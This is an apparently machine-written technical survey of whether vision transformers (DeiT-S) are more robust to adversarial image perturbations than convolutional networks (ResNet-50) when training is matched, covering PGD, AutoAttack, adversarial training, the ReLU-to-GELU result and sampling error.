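# Adversarial robustness of transformers and convolutional networks when both are trained the same way

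## The two kinds of network, the attacks, and what a matched comparison requires

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone has deliberately altered the input to make it fail. For image classifiers, the alteration is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels, too weak for a person to notice. A network with ordinary training loses nearly all its accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by a few brightness levels.

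Convolutional networks slide small filters over the image and were the standard tool for image recognition through the 2010s. Vision transformers, which arrived in 2020, cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another by an operation called self-attention. In 2021 several research groups attacked networks of both kinds and reported that the transformers held up better. But the networks also differed in size, training data and most other details of training, so it was unclear whether self-attention explained much of the difference. Answering that requires retraining both kinds under matched conditions, usually with the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S, which are close in size.

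### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family. A convolution layer moves a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so a filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. In the 50-layer version, an opening layer of 7×7 filters and a pooling step reduce a 224×224 image to a 56×56 grid. Sixteen blocks follow, each with a 1×1, a 3×3 and another 1×1 convolution. Across these blocks the grid shrinks to 7×7 and the number of values at each position grows to 2,048. The network averages over the final grid and feeds the result to a linear layer, which outputs a score for each of 1,000 classes. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input $x$ to the output of its convolutions $F$, giving $F(x) + x$. The convolutions therefore only have to learn a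 correction to $x$, which made such deep networks trainable. The activation function, the nonlinear step between convolutions, is ReLU, $\max(0, x)$. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters.

In the usual recipe for ResNet-50, He and colleagues trained on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1k, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling. They used only light augmentation (random alteration of training images), consisting of crops, mirror images and colour changes. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) used a common fixed version of this recipe, with 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and reached 76.9% accuracy. The network can be more accurate than this, though. *ResNet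 strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reached 80.4% with an unchanged ResNet-50 by using a newer and more demanding training procedure.

DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. The design goes back to Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, whose networks did well after pretraining on very large image collections. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, showed that a suitable recipe makes ImageNet-1k sufficient, and they offered DeiT-S as the counterpart of ResNet-50. It cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers, to which the network adds a code for the patch's position. Twelve identical layers then process these vectors together with one extra vector, the class token, from which the network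 reads off its answer at the end. In each layer, every vector yields a query, a key and a value, and self-attention computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. In words, each patch receives a weighted average of all the values, with the largest weights on the patches whose keys best fit its query. Any patch can therefore draw on any other from the first layer onward, whereas a 3×3 filter reaches only immediate neighbours. A small feed-forward network with the activation function GELU completes the layer. DeiT-S has about 22 million parameters.

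The usual recipe for the transformer differs considerably from the ResNet one. It uses AdamW, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each parameter, and lowers the learning rate smoothly along a cosine curve. Bai and colleagues point to work that found the gradients of attention modules to be very unequal in size, a condition in which adaptive optimizers like AdamW work well and SGD works badly. The recipe also uses heavy augmentation, because a transformer has no built-in preference for local patterns and overfits ImageNet-1k without it. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. The original schedule runs for 300 epochs and adds further regularization, including Random Erasing, which blanks out part of the image. Each recipe was developed to suit its own network, which makes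 a fair comparison difficult.

### Attacks and robust accuracy

Take an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and let $L$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less weight on the correct label. An adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ that stays close to $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. The most common measure of closeness is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which looks only at the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker then tries to solve

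$$\max_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale them to 0 to 1, so the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to four steps. Several early studies used a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step and roughly a sixteenth of the usual budget. A ranking of networks at 0.001 need not hold at 4/255. The budget and the kind of change allowed define the threat model. Other threat models limit the total size of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) or confine it to a patch of the image.

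Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Most attacks in this literature are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients through it.

The workhorse among them is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. It repeats the update

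$$x'_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\!\left(x'_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x'_t, y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, then clips any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. PGD-5 takes five such steps and PGD-100 takes a hundred. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step.

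Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. If the attack finds an adversarial example, that proves the network fails on that image. If it finds none, there may be none to find, or the attack may have stopped too early or got stuck where the gradient was uninformative. Sampling noise aside, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

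Weak attacks overstate the robustness of the two kinds of network by different amounts, which can make a comparison misleading. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and a ResNet-50 variant at a perturbation budget of 0.001. Under 40 steps of PGD, the transformer kept 40.0% accuracy and the convolutional network 28.2%. Under a stronger set of attacks, those figures fell to 7.9% and 13.2%, which left the transformer about 5 points behind instead of about 12 ahead.

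The reversal can also go the other way. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) trained ViT-L/32, a large transformer with 32×32 patches, and a very large ResNet on ImageNet-1k alone and compared them. The ResNet was ahead under FGSM, 33.3% to 26.3%, but the transformer was ahead under eight steps of PGD, 16.0% to 10.5%. They suspect that a one-step attack does unusually well against the transformer because its patch-embedding layer is a single large linear map, so one gradient already lines up into a pattern that covers a wide region.

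The stronger set of attacks in the Swin-S example is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximize. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Square Attack uses no gradients and relies on querying the network and observing its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein observed that for some classifiers one of the attacks fails dramatically while at least one other still works, which is the main argument for using several. They also fixed every setting in advance, so researchers cannot tune the test in favour of their own network, by accident or otherwise.

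AutoAttack has become the standard measure, but the accuracy it gives is still an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack value.

### Adversarial training

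At the usual budget, ordinary training leaves very little to compare. In the ImageNet tests by Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack at a budget of 0.01, still below 4/255, pushed every network below 1%. Comparisons at realistic budgets therefore rely on adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has altered. Formally, it seeks the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

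where $D$ is the training data and $\delta$ is the perturbation added to the image $x$.

The inner maximization is the attack. It holds the weights fixed and searches, separately for each image, for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the gradient step on the weights uses the perturbed images. The two alternate batch by batch, so the perturbations always target the current network.

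Training code approximates the inner problem with a few steps of PGD, each of which requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. Bai and colleagues used a single step to save computation. The training attack, including its budget and number of steps, is therefore part of the training recipe, and a comparison has to hold it equal. The test attack should be stronger than the training attack, because a network can learn to resist a one-step attack and still fail against one with more steps.

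### What the early verdicts compared

Shao and colleagues downloaded public checkpoints (files of finished weights) instead of training their own ImageNet networks, and attacked each on 1,000 test images. Their main transformer, labeled ViT-S/16, kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, while no convolutional network did better than 21.6%. From this they concluded that transformers are more robust. But their ViT-S/16 has 49 million parameters, more than twice as many as DeiT-S despite the similar label, and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. Most of the convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k. Two were pretrained on even larger collections but were no more robust, which is some evidence that extra data does not fully explain the gap.

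Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared several sizes of transformer and ResNet within each of three pretraining sets, which ranged from 1.3 million to 300 million images. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness step. They concluded that transformers with enough pretraining are at least as robust as ResNets, but that conclusion covered many kinds of disturbance, including fog, blur and paintings of familiar objects. The results on adversarial attacks were mixed. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86 million parameters, had 14.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.0% for a ResNet with 45 million. That lead disappeared with either of the larger pretraining sets, and the takeaways at the end of the paper describe the two kinds of network as equally vulnerable to PGD.

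Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, also tested public checkpoints and found transformers the most robust. PGD with a budget of 0.3/255 succeeded on 86.3% of images against ResNet-50 and 68.3% against a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone. They conceded that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out every factor other than the architecture.

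Bai and colleagues centred their critique on that concession. They wrote that these evaluations by default compare ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with 86 million, and that the training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differ. This criticism applies well to Shao and colleagues but only partly to Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who held the pretraining data equal and whose transformers were not always larger. In their ViT-L/32 example, the ResNet has 965 million parameters and the transformer has 307 million. However, they took the transformer checkpoints from one earlier paper and the ResNet checkpoints from another, so they had no control over the rest of either training recipe.

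The tables by Shao and colleagues contain a good test of how much a training recipe can matter, because three of their checkpoints share one architecture. The first is ViT-B, and the second is DeiT-B, which Touvron and colleagues state has the same architecture. The third is a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

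| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at 0.001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | ImageNet-1k, heavy augmentation | 81.3 | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 75.7 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | ImageNet-1k, no strong augmentation | 76.7 | 59.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | ImageNet-1k | 77.6 | 13.2 |

Results for this one transformer design vary by 39 points because of training alone. Its lead over the convolutional network is 7, 27 or 47 points, depending on the checkpoint, so none of these gaps measures the effect of the architecture. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error on each figure is only about one or two points, too small to explain the spread.

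The table does not show that architecture is irrelevant, either. All three transformers beat the ResNet variant, and so does DeiT-S, which scores 30.2% at about the same size and with no extra data. But the table includes no ResNet trained with SAM or heavy augmentation, so we can't tell how much its 13.2% would change.

### Ways to match

The most literal way to match the two networks is to train both with the same recipe, including the data, optimizer, schedule, augmentation and training attack. Any remaining gap must then come from the networks, or from chance if the study trained each only once. But the result holds only for that recipe, which can suit one network much better than the other. In the extreme case, one of them hardly trains at all. When Bai and colleagues simply gave ResNet-50 the transformer's AdamW optimizer, its adversarial training collapsed, so a ranking under those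 settings would not be useful evidence about convolution. Repeating the comparison under several shared recipes helps, because a ranking that holds under all of them is harder to attribute to any one.

With separately tuned recipes, each network instead gets the settings that work best for it. Shao and colleagues, in a later revision that responds to Bai and colleagues, defend their use of public checkpoints on this ground, arguing that a common setting may be suboptimal and biased toward some models. The principle is reasonable, but these checkpoints are a weak example of it because the networks' designers generally tuned for clean accuracy, with very unequal amounts of data, and the table above shows how poorly clean accuracy tracks robust accuracy.

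In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) tune the training settings for robust accuracy. They argue that a recipe made for ordinary training can be wrong for adversarial training, where the perturbations already make the images harder to learn, and that a transformer may look weak only because it inherited the wrong settings. Practitioners can use a comparison of separately tuned networks to choose between them, but they can't tell from it whether the network or its settings produced the result. The comparison also becomes less fair as the tuning effort becomes more unequal. If one network gets thirty trial runs and the other gets its settings from a 2015 paper, the gap in their results partly reflects that difference in effort.

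A researcher can also add a single component from the transformer to ResNet-50, retrain it, and measure how much of the gap closes. This is the best way to find out where a gap comes from. However, components interact, so one that has no effect alone may matter in combination, and an effect measured in ResNet-50 may differ in size in another network. Closing a gap with one component also doesn't prove that its absence was the only possible cause.

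Published studies mostly mix these approaches. For their main comparison, Bai and colleagues chose networks of similar size and cut the transformer's schedule to the ResNet's 100 epochs, which brought DeiT-S to 76.8% clean accuracy, against 76.9% for ResNet-50. But each network kept its own optimizer and augmentation. "Matched" seldom means identical in this literature, so it helps to check what each study held equal.

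The activation function could be classed as either architecture or training. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, which gives a similar curve without the kink. According to earlier work cited by Bai and colleagues, the kink weakens adversarial training. Switching between ReLU and GELU adds no parameters and takes about one line of code, so it seems like a training choice, and Bai and colleagues count it among the transformer's "training recipes". But the function stays in the network after training and changes what the network computes, which is a good reason to call it architecture.

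The interpretation of a result can depend on whether the activation function counts as part of the training recipe or the architecture. In one study, replacing ReLU with GELU was the change that made ResNet-50 as robust as DeiT-S under adversarial training. If GELU is part of the recipe, the two architectures tie once they share it. The standard ResNet-50 was the less robust design if GELU is part of the architecture, but for a reason unrelated to convolution or self-attention. The distinction is even harder to draw for ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network whose designers borrowed GELU from transformers along with layer normalization, larger filters and an opening layer that cuts the image into patches.

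## ResNet-50 against DeiT-S under adversarial training

Bai and colleagues presented the best-known matched comparison at NeurIPS 2021. They trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S adversarially on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, and the two networks withstood AutoAttack on almost exactly the same share of images. They had also tried to train each network with the other's settings, but most of those attempts failed, which limits what can be concluded from the similar results.

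### Before adversarial training

Bai and colleagues first attacked both networks after ordinary training, using the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, ResNet-50 kept 17.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and DeiT-S kept 22.1%. At 4/255, both fell to 0%.

The transformer's lead of 4.3 points at the small budget is in the same direction as in the early studies, but much smaller. With the same attack and budget, Shao and colleagues had measured 30.2% for DeiT-S and 13.2% for their ResNet-50 variant, a gap of 17 points. Much of the difference between the two gaps probably comes from the shorter and lighter recipe that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S, though the gaps aren't strictly comparable because Shao and colleagues used 1,000 images and a slightly different ResNet. The 4.3-point lead can't be attributed to architecture, because DeiT-S was still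 trained with AdamW and heavy augmentation, while ResNet-50 had neither.

At 4/255 there is nothing left to rank, so the rest of the experiment uses adversarial training.

### Exchanging the recipes

Bai and colleagues trained both networks against the same attack, a single PGD step with a budget of 4/255, and otherwise started from each network's usual recipe. ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S's training collapsed, and it reached only about 4% accuracy under PGD-5.

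They attribute this to too much regularization. Heavy augmentation had already distorted and blended the training images before the attack perturbed them, and they think this made the images too hard for DeiT-S to learn from.

To fix this, they used an augmentation warm-up. Over the first ten epochs, a tenth of the schedule, they gradually raised the augmentation strength, for example from 1 to 9 on RandAugment's distortion scale, and then trained at full strength. DeiT-S now reached about 44% accuracy under PGD-5, a gain of 40 points. Judged on the first run alone, ResNet-50 would have appeared to be ahead by more than 30 points.

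The collapse also disappeared when Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S on the ResNet recipe, with SGD, stepwise cuts in the learning rate and no heavy augmentation. But clean accuracy was 59.9%, 6.6 points lower than with the warm-up, and accuracy under PGD-100 was 31.9%, 8.4 points lower. They attribute the drop to the missing augmentation and the poor fit between SGD and attention modules. Both explanations are plausible, but the optimizer, schedule and augmentation all changed at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 8.4-point drop.

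The reverse experiment applied parts of the DeiT-S training recipe to ResNet-50. With AdamW, adversarial training collapsed. With heavy augmentation, it was very unstable and sometimes collapsed, which the paper again attributes to over-regularization.

Bai and colleagues did not follow up on either of these failures as they had with DeiT-S. The warm-up had fixed the same problem in the transformer, but they don't mention trying it on ResNet-50. They also don't give the learning rate for the AdamW run or say whether they tried more than one. AdamW can train a ResNet-50 on ordinary images. In the same study it reached 76.4% clean accuracy, a point below SGD on the same cosine schedule. The collapse is therefore evidence against one combination of settings, but much weaker evidence that ResNet-50 can't be adversarially trained with AdamW.

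### Replacing ReLU with GELU

When each network was trained with the recipe that worked for it, DeiT-S was ahead by 8 points under PGD-100 and 9 under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activation function with the transformer's GELU, leaving its optimizer, schedule and augmentation unchanged.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 with ReLU | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S (GELU) |
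|---|---|---|---|
| On unaltered images | 66.77 | 67.38 | 66.50 |
| Under PGD-5 | 38.70 | 44.01 | 43.95 |
| Under PGD-10 | 34.19 | 40.98 | 41.03 |
| Under PGD-50 | 32.47 | 40.28 | 40.34 |
| Under PGD-100 | 32.26 | 40.27 | 40.32 |
| Under AutoAttack | 26.41 | 35.51 | 35.50 |

With GELU, ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S. Its clean accuracy also rose slightly. The two networks, which both use GELU, stayed within 0.1 percentage points of each other under every attack.

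The range of attacks also helps rule out some spurious explanations for the result. None of the three networks learned to resist only the one-step attack it trained against, since all keep a good part of their accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and the last 50 steps lower it by at most 0.2 points. AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 5 to 6 points, so accuracy under PGD-100 overstates the robustness of all three.

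GELU's advantage over ReLU grows as the attacks get stronger, from 5.3 points under PGD-5 to 8.0 under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack. If GELU only made the gradients less useful to an attacker, without making the network harder to fool, its advantage should shrink, especially since AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients. The ReLU network's PGD-5 score overstates its robustness the most, because it loses 12.3 points between PGD-5 and AutoAttack, while the other two networks lose about 8.5 each.

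### Why a smooth activation might help

Bai and colleagues take their explanation from smooth adversarial training, a method that their co-author Cihang Xie had proposed with other colleagues in 2020. It keeps adversarial training as it is but replaces ReLU with a smooth activation function.

To see why the kink could matter, take one layer that computes $h = \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the input is

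$$\nabla_x L = W^{\top}\big(\sigma'(Wx) \odot \nabla_h L\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every unit's contribution passes through the slope $\sigma'$. If the input of a ReLU unit sits at 0.01 and a tiny perturbation moves it to −0.01, its contribution to the gradient goes from full to nothing. With GELU the slope in the same case moves from about 0.51 to 0.49.

The attack in adversarial training relies on this gradient. A single-step attack computes it only once, at or near the original image, and then uses the whole perturbation budget in that direction. If many units switch on or off along the way, the gradient at the start poorly predicts the loss at the end. The perturbation is then weaker than the budget allows, and the network trains on examples that are too easy. The gradient for the weights passes through the same slopes, so the weight updates also become erratic.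 Xie's group claimed that smooth functions give both harder training examples and better weight updates.

This fits the results in the table fairly well. A network trained against weak perturbations should seem passably robust under five PGD steps but lose accuracy under stronger attacks, and the ReLU network does lose the most. ReLU's kink may also harm ResNet-50 more than it would a transformer, because ResNet-50 applies its activation function 49 times between input and output, while DeiT-S applies GELU only in its twelve feed-forward networks.

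Other researchers dispute that smoothness is what counts. Singla, Singla and colleagues, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that the relevant property is curvature, which they define as the largest value of the activation's second derivative, $\sigma''$. For a two-layer network with output $f(x) = w_2^{\top}\sigma(W_1 x)$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

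$$\nabla_x^2 f(x) = W_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1 x) \odot w_2\big)\,W_1 ,$$

so a more sharply curved activation tends to give a more sharply curved output. They combine this with an earlier bound on the smallest perturbation $\delta^*$, in the $\ell_2$ norm, that changes the predicted class. Let $c$ be the output's distance from the decision threshold, $g$ the gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the matrix above. If a second-order approximation of $f$ holds near $x$, then

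$$\|\delta^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $c$ and $\|g\|$ both equal to 1, the guaranteed distance is about 1 when $\nu$ is close to zero and 0.5 when $\nu$ is 4. Curvature can bend the output toward the threshold, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to reach it. Singla and colleagues offer this as intuition and say they have not proved a strict relation between activation curvature and robustness.

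Their experiments bear more directly on the GELU result because they used a stronger training attack. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, and tested with 20 steps and five restarts. After 200 epochs, robust accuracy was 49.25% with ReLU and 49.31% with GELU. At the best checkpoint during training, ReLU led by 51.06% to 50.15%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, GELU led by 2.8 points at the end of training and by 0.4 at the best checkpoint. All of these differences are much smaller than the nine-point difference on ImageNet.

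In those runs on CIFAR-10, GELU, which has lower curvature than ReLU, overfitted less but brought almost no gain in test accuracy. At the end of training, the ReLU network resisted attack on 82% of its training images and 49% of the test images, compared with 65% and 49% for the GELU network. Singla and colleagues found that LeakyReLU also reduced overfitting; it has a kink, but a milder one when its two slopes are close together. LiSHT, which is smooth but has high curvature, finished below ReLU on both datasets, so smoothness alone is evidently not enough to improve on ReLU.

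*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) suggests that activation functions with moderate curvature give the best robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu built a family of activation functions with an adjustable maximum second derivative. One branch is $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$, whose second derivative peaks at $\alpha/2$ and which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. They trained networks with many values of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose with curvature at first, peaked when the maximum second derivative was between about 4 and 10, and then declined. The pattern held for ResNet-18 and a larger convolutional network, and for three methods of adversarial training. They trained each setting only once, so the exact limits of the range are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain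 a similar rise and fall in so many curves.

GELU's second derivative peaks at $2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.8, well below that range. If the finding carries over to ImageNet, GELU improves on ReLU but is too smooth, and a somewhat sharper function would do better. The finding also helps explain the best-checkpoint scores from Singla and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where accuracy among the four smooth functions drops slightly as curvature falls, from 50.31% for LiSHT to 49.41% for SiLU, which has the lowest curvature.

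*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) provides some counter-evidence. It compared eleven activation functions in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and ranked ReLU best. But that ranking is based on FGSM, a one-step attack, and the ImageNet figures above show that weak attacks overstate ReLU's robustness. In the paper's results with many-step PGD, CeLU had higher clean and robust accuracy than ReLU.

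The networks that Bai and colleagues trained did gain nine points when GELU replaced ReLU, but the cause is less settled than they suggest. The gain may depend a good deal on their single-step training attack, because a misleading gradient does the most harm when the attack takes only one step. With ten steps, on a different dataset and a smaller network, the gain almost disappeared. They could test this by retraining the ReLU and GELU versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several PGD steps and everything else unchanged, but they do not report doing so.

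### What the tied networks had in common

The abstract of the paper speaks of a "unified training setup". For the two networks that tied, the setup was as follows.

| Setting | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k |
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Training attack | One PGD step, 4/255 | One PGD step, 4/255 |
| Activation function | GELU | GELU |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
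| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Schedule | Tenfold cuts at epochs 30, 60 and 90 | Cosine |
| Heavy augmentation | None | RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, with warm-up |

The two networks share a training recipe only in the upper half of the comparison. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S tie under separate recipes, each made up of the network's usual settings plus one fix. The abstract also says that convolutional networks can be as robust as transformers if they properly adopt the transformers' training recipes. However, ResNet-50 adopted only the activation function, because it could not train successfully with the transformer's optimizer or augmentation.

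The result still counts against the earlier claim that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues produced a convolutional network that is as robust as their transformer, with about the same size and the same data and training attack. This shows that convolution doesn't hold ResNet-50 below the level that DeiT-S reached, but not that the two designs have the same maximum robustness. The networks tied at that level partly because Bai and colleagues stopped making repairs there, and Debenedetti and colleagues later found a better training recipe for DeiT-S.

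Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S on the ResNet recipe, which allows the paper's closest comparison under identical training, though they don't develop it. DeiT-S reached 31.9% under PGD-100, while ResNet-50 reached 32.26% with ReLU and 40.27% with GELU. DeiT-S also uses GELU, so with the recipe and activation both matched, the convolutional network leads by more than 8 points. ResNet-50's collapse with AdamW suggests that DeiT-S would lead on the transformer's recipe. A ranking from either recipe alone would therefore mostly reflect the researcher's choice of settings.

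The paper also tests only three of the four combinations of network and activation function, leaving out DeiT-S with ReLU, so its results can't show whether the activation accounts for the whole original difference between the networks. If DeiT-S with ReLU fell to around 26% under AutoAttack, the activation would explain the whole difference, and the networks would tie whenever they shared one. If it stayed near 35%, the transformer would remain robust with a kinked activation that makes ResNet-50 much less robust. That would be a kind of architectural advantage, even though an easy change to ResNet-50 cancels it.

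The ResNet-50 experiments have a similar gap. Bai and colleagues describe training failures with AdamW and with heavy augmentation before they introduce GELU, and they do not mention trying either again afterwards. If the kink in ReLU was making the training gradients erratic, a ResNet-50 with GELU might have trained under settings where the original failed. The two models could then have been compared under identical recipes.

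The tie also comes from tests under one threat model, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, which both networks were trained against. Other researchers have since attacked the same two models with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

A difference of 0.01 percentage points on 50,000 images is five images, too few to show which model is more robust. The true difference could be larger, so it is useful to estimate how large.

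Treat the validation set as a random sample from all the images the networks might face. If the two networks were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.355 \times 0.645}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0030,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs about 0.6 points either side of zero. By the same formula, the 9.1-point gain from GELU is more than 30 standard errors.

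Both networks were tested on the same images, and when one misclassifies an image, the other is more likely to do so too, so the unpaired formula overstates the standard error. The paired formula needs $d$, the share of images on which exactly one of the networks is right. When the accuracies are equal, the standard error is $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ were 20%, for instance, the standard error would be 0.2 points. Bai and colleagues don't report $d$, but anyone could compute it by rerunning the attack on the models they released.

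These calculations account only for the random choice of test images. Two training runs of the same recipe also end with somewhat different robust accuracies, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Bai and colleagues give one figure per network, without error bars, and do not describe repeating the training with other random seeds. They also released a single checkpoint for each of the three adversarially trained networks, with the scores in the table above. The comparison therefore appears to rest on one training run per network.

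How much this matters depends on the variation between training runs, which nobody measured here. If repeated runs of each recipe had a standard deviation of half a point, a figure chosen only for illustration, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from training alone. With sampling error added, a true gap of up to about 1.5 points in either direction would be compatible with the observed tie. It is therefore fair to call the two models equal to within a point or two, and the match to the second decimal is a coincidence. The nine-point gain from GELU is much less doubtful, since variation between runs would have to be enormous to produce it, but a second ReLU run would have been reassuring because several other runs in the experiment collapsed.

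### How papers from 2026 report the result

The experiment is now mostly cited as a one-line finding that tends to overstate the results. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of the weaknesses of transformers, write that convolutional networks "match or even outperform" vision transformers against strong attacks like PGD once capacity and training settings match. The adversarially trained networks do match, but ResNet-50 leads by only 0.06 points under PGD-5 and 0.01 under AutoAttack, and DeiT-S leads by similarly tiny amounts under PGD with 10, 50 or 100 steps. The training settings also differed, as the second table shows.

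Mondal and Jagtap also describe the transformer as more fragile in adversarial training and say collapse is less common in convolutional networks. The experiment partly supports this, since only DeiT-S failed on its own default recipe. But each network collapsed under some version of the transformer's settings, and ResNet-50 was no more stable than DeiT-S when trained outside its own recipe.

Later in the same review, Mondal and Jagtap return to the older view that transformers are more robust. They credit a form of adversarial training, which they attribute to Shao and colleagues, with raising transformers to 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 16.7% for convolutional networks. The 59.8% matches the score that Shao and colleagues gave for a ViT-B/16 trained with SAM and without adversarial training, at an attack budget of 0.001. This 43-point lead is not comparable with the review's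 earlier result, in which transformers and convolutional networks were level, because the attack budgets differ sixteenfold and ViT-B/16 is about four times the size of DeiT-S.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, state the conclusion more carefully. They report the finding that transformers are not inherently more robust, but also cite work that found the opposite. They do repeat the claim that the training settings were unified. Their own contribution is a theoretical analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer, in which moderately large training perturbations keep the attention weights close to uniform, so the network behaves like a linear model. This is surprising if self-attention is the source of robustness, but they analyse no convolutional network, and their two-layer model is much simpler than DeiT-S.

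*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in February 2026, ranks vision transformers above convolutional networks on a "spectral robustness score". To compute the score, Luo splits images into bands of spatial frequency, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and estimates how much each band contributes to a network's predictions. The score correlates with errors under adversarial attack, but it is an indirect measure, and a ranking based on it doesn't contradict a tie in robust accuracy between two particular networks after adversarial training.

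## The same two networks without adversarial training: texture patches and shifted images

Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both drop to 0% accuracy when an attacker makes small changes across the whole image at the usual budget. Bai and colleagues therefore compared them under an attack that changes only a few patches. DeiT-S was 28 points more accurate, but changing ResNet-50's data augmentation erased the lead. They also found a large gap on images that no attacker had altered, and similarly matching the training setups barely narrowed it.

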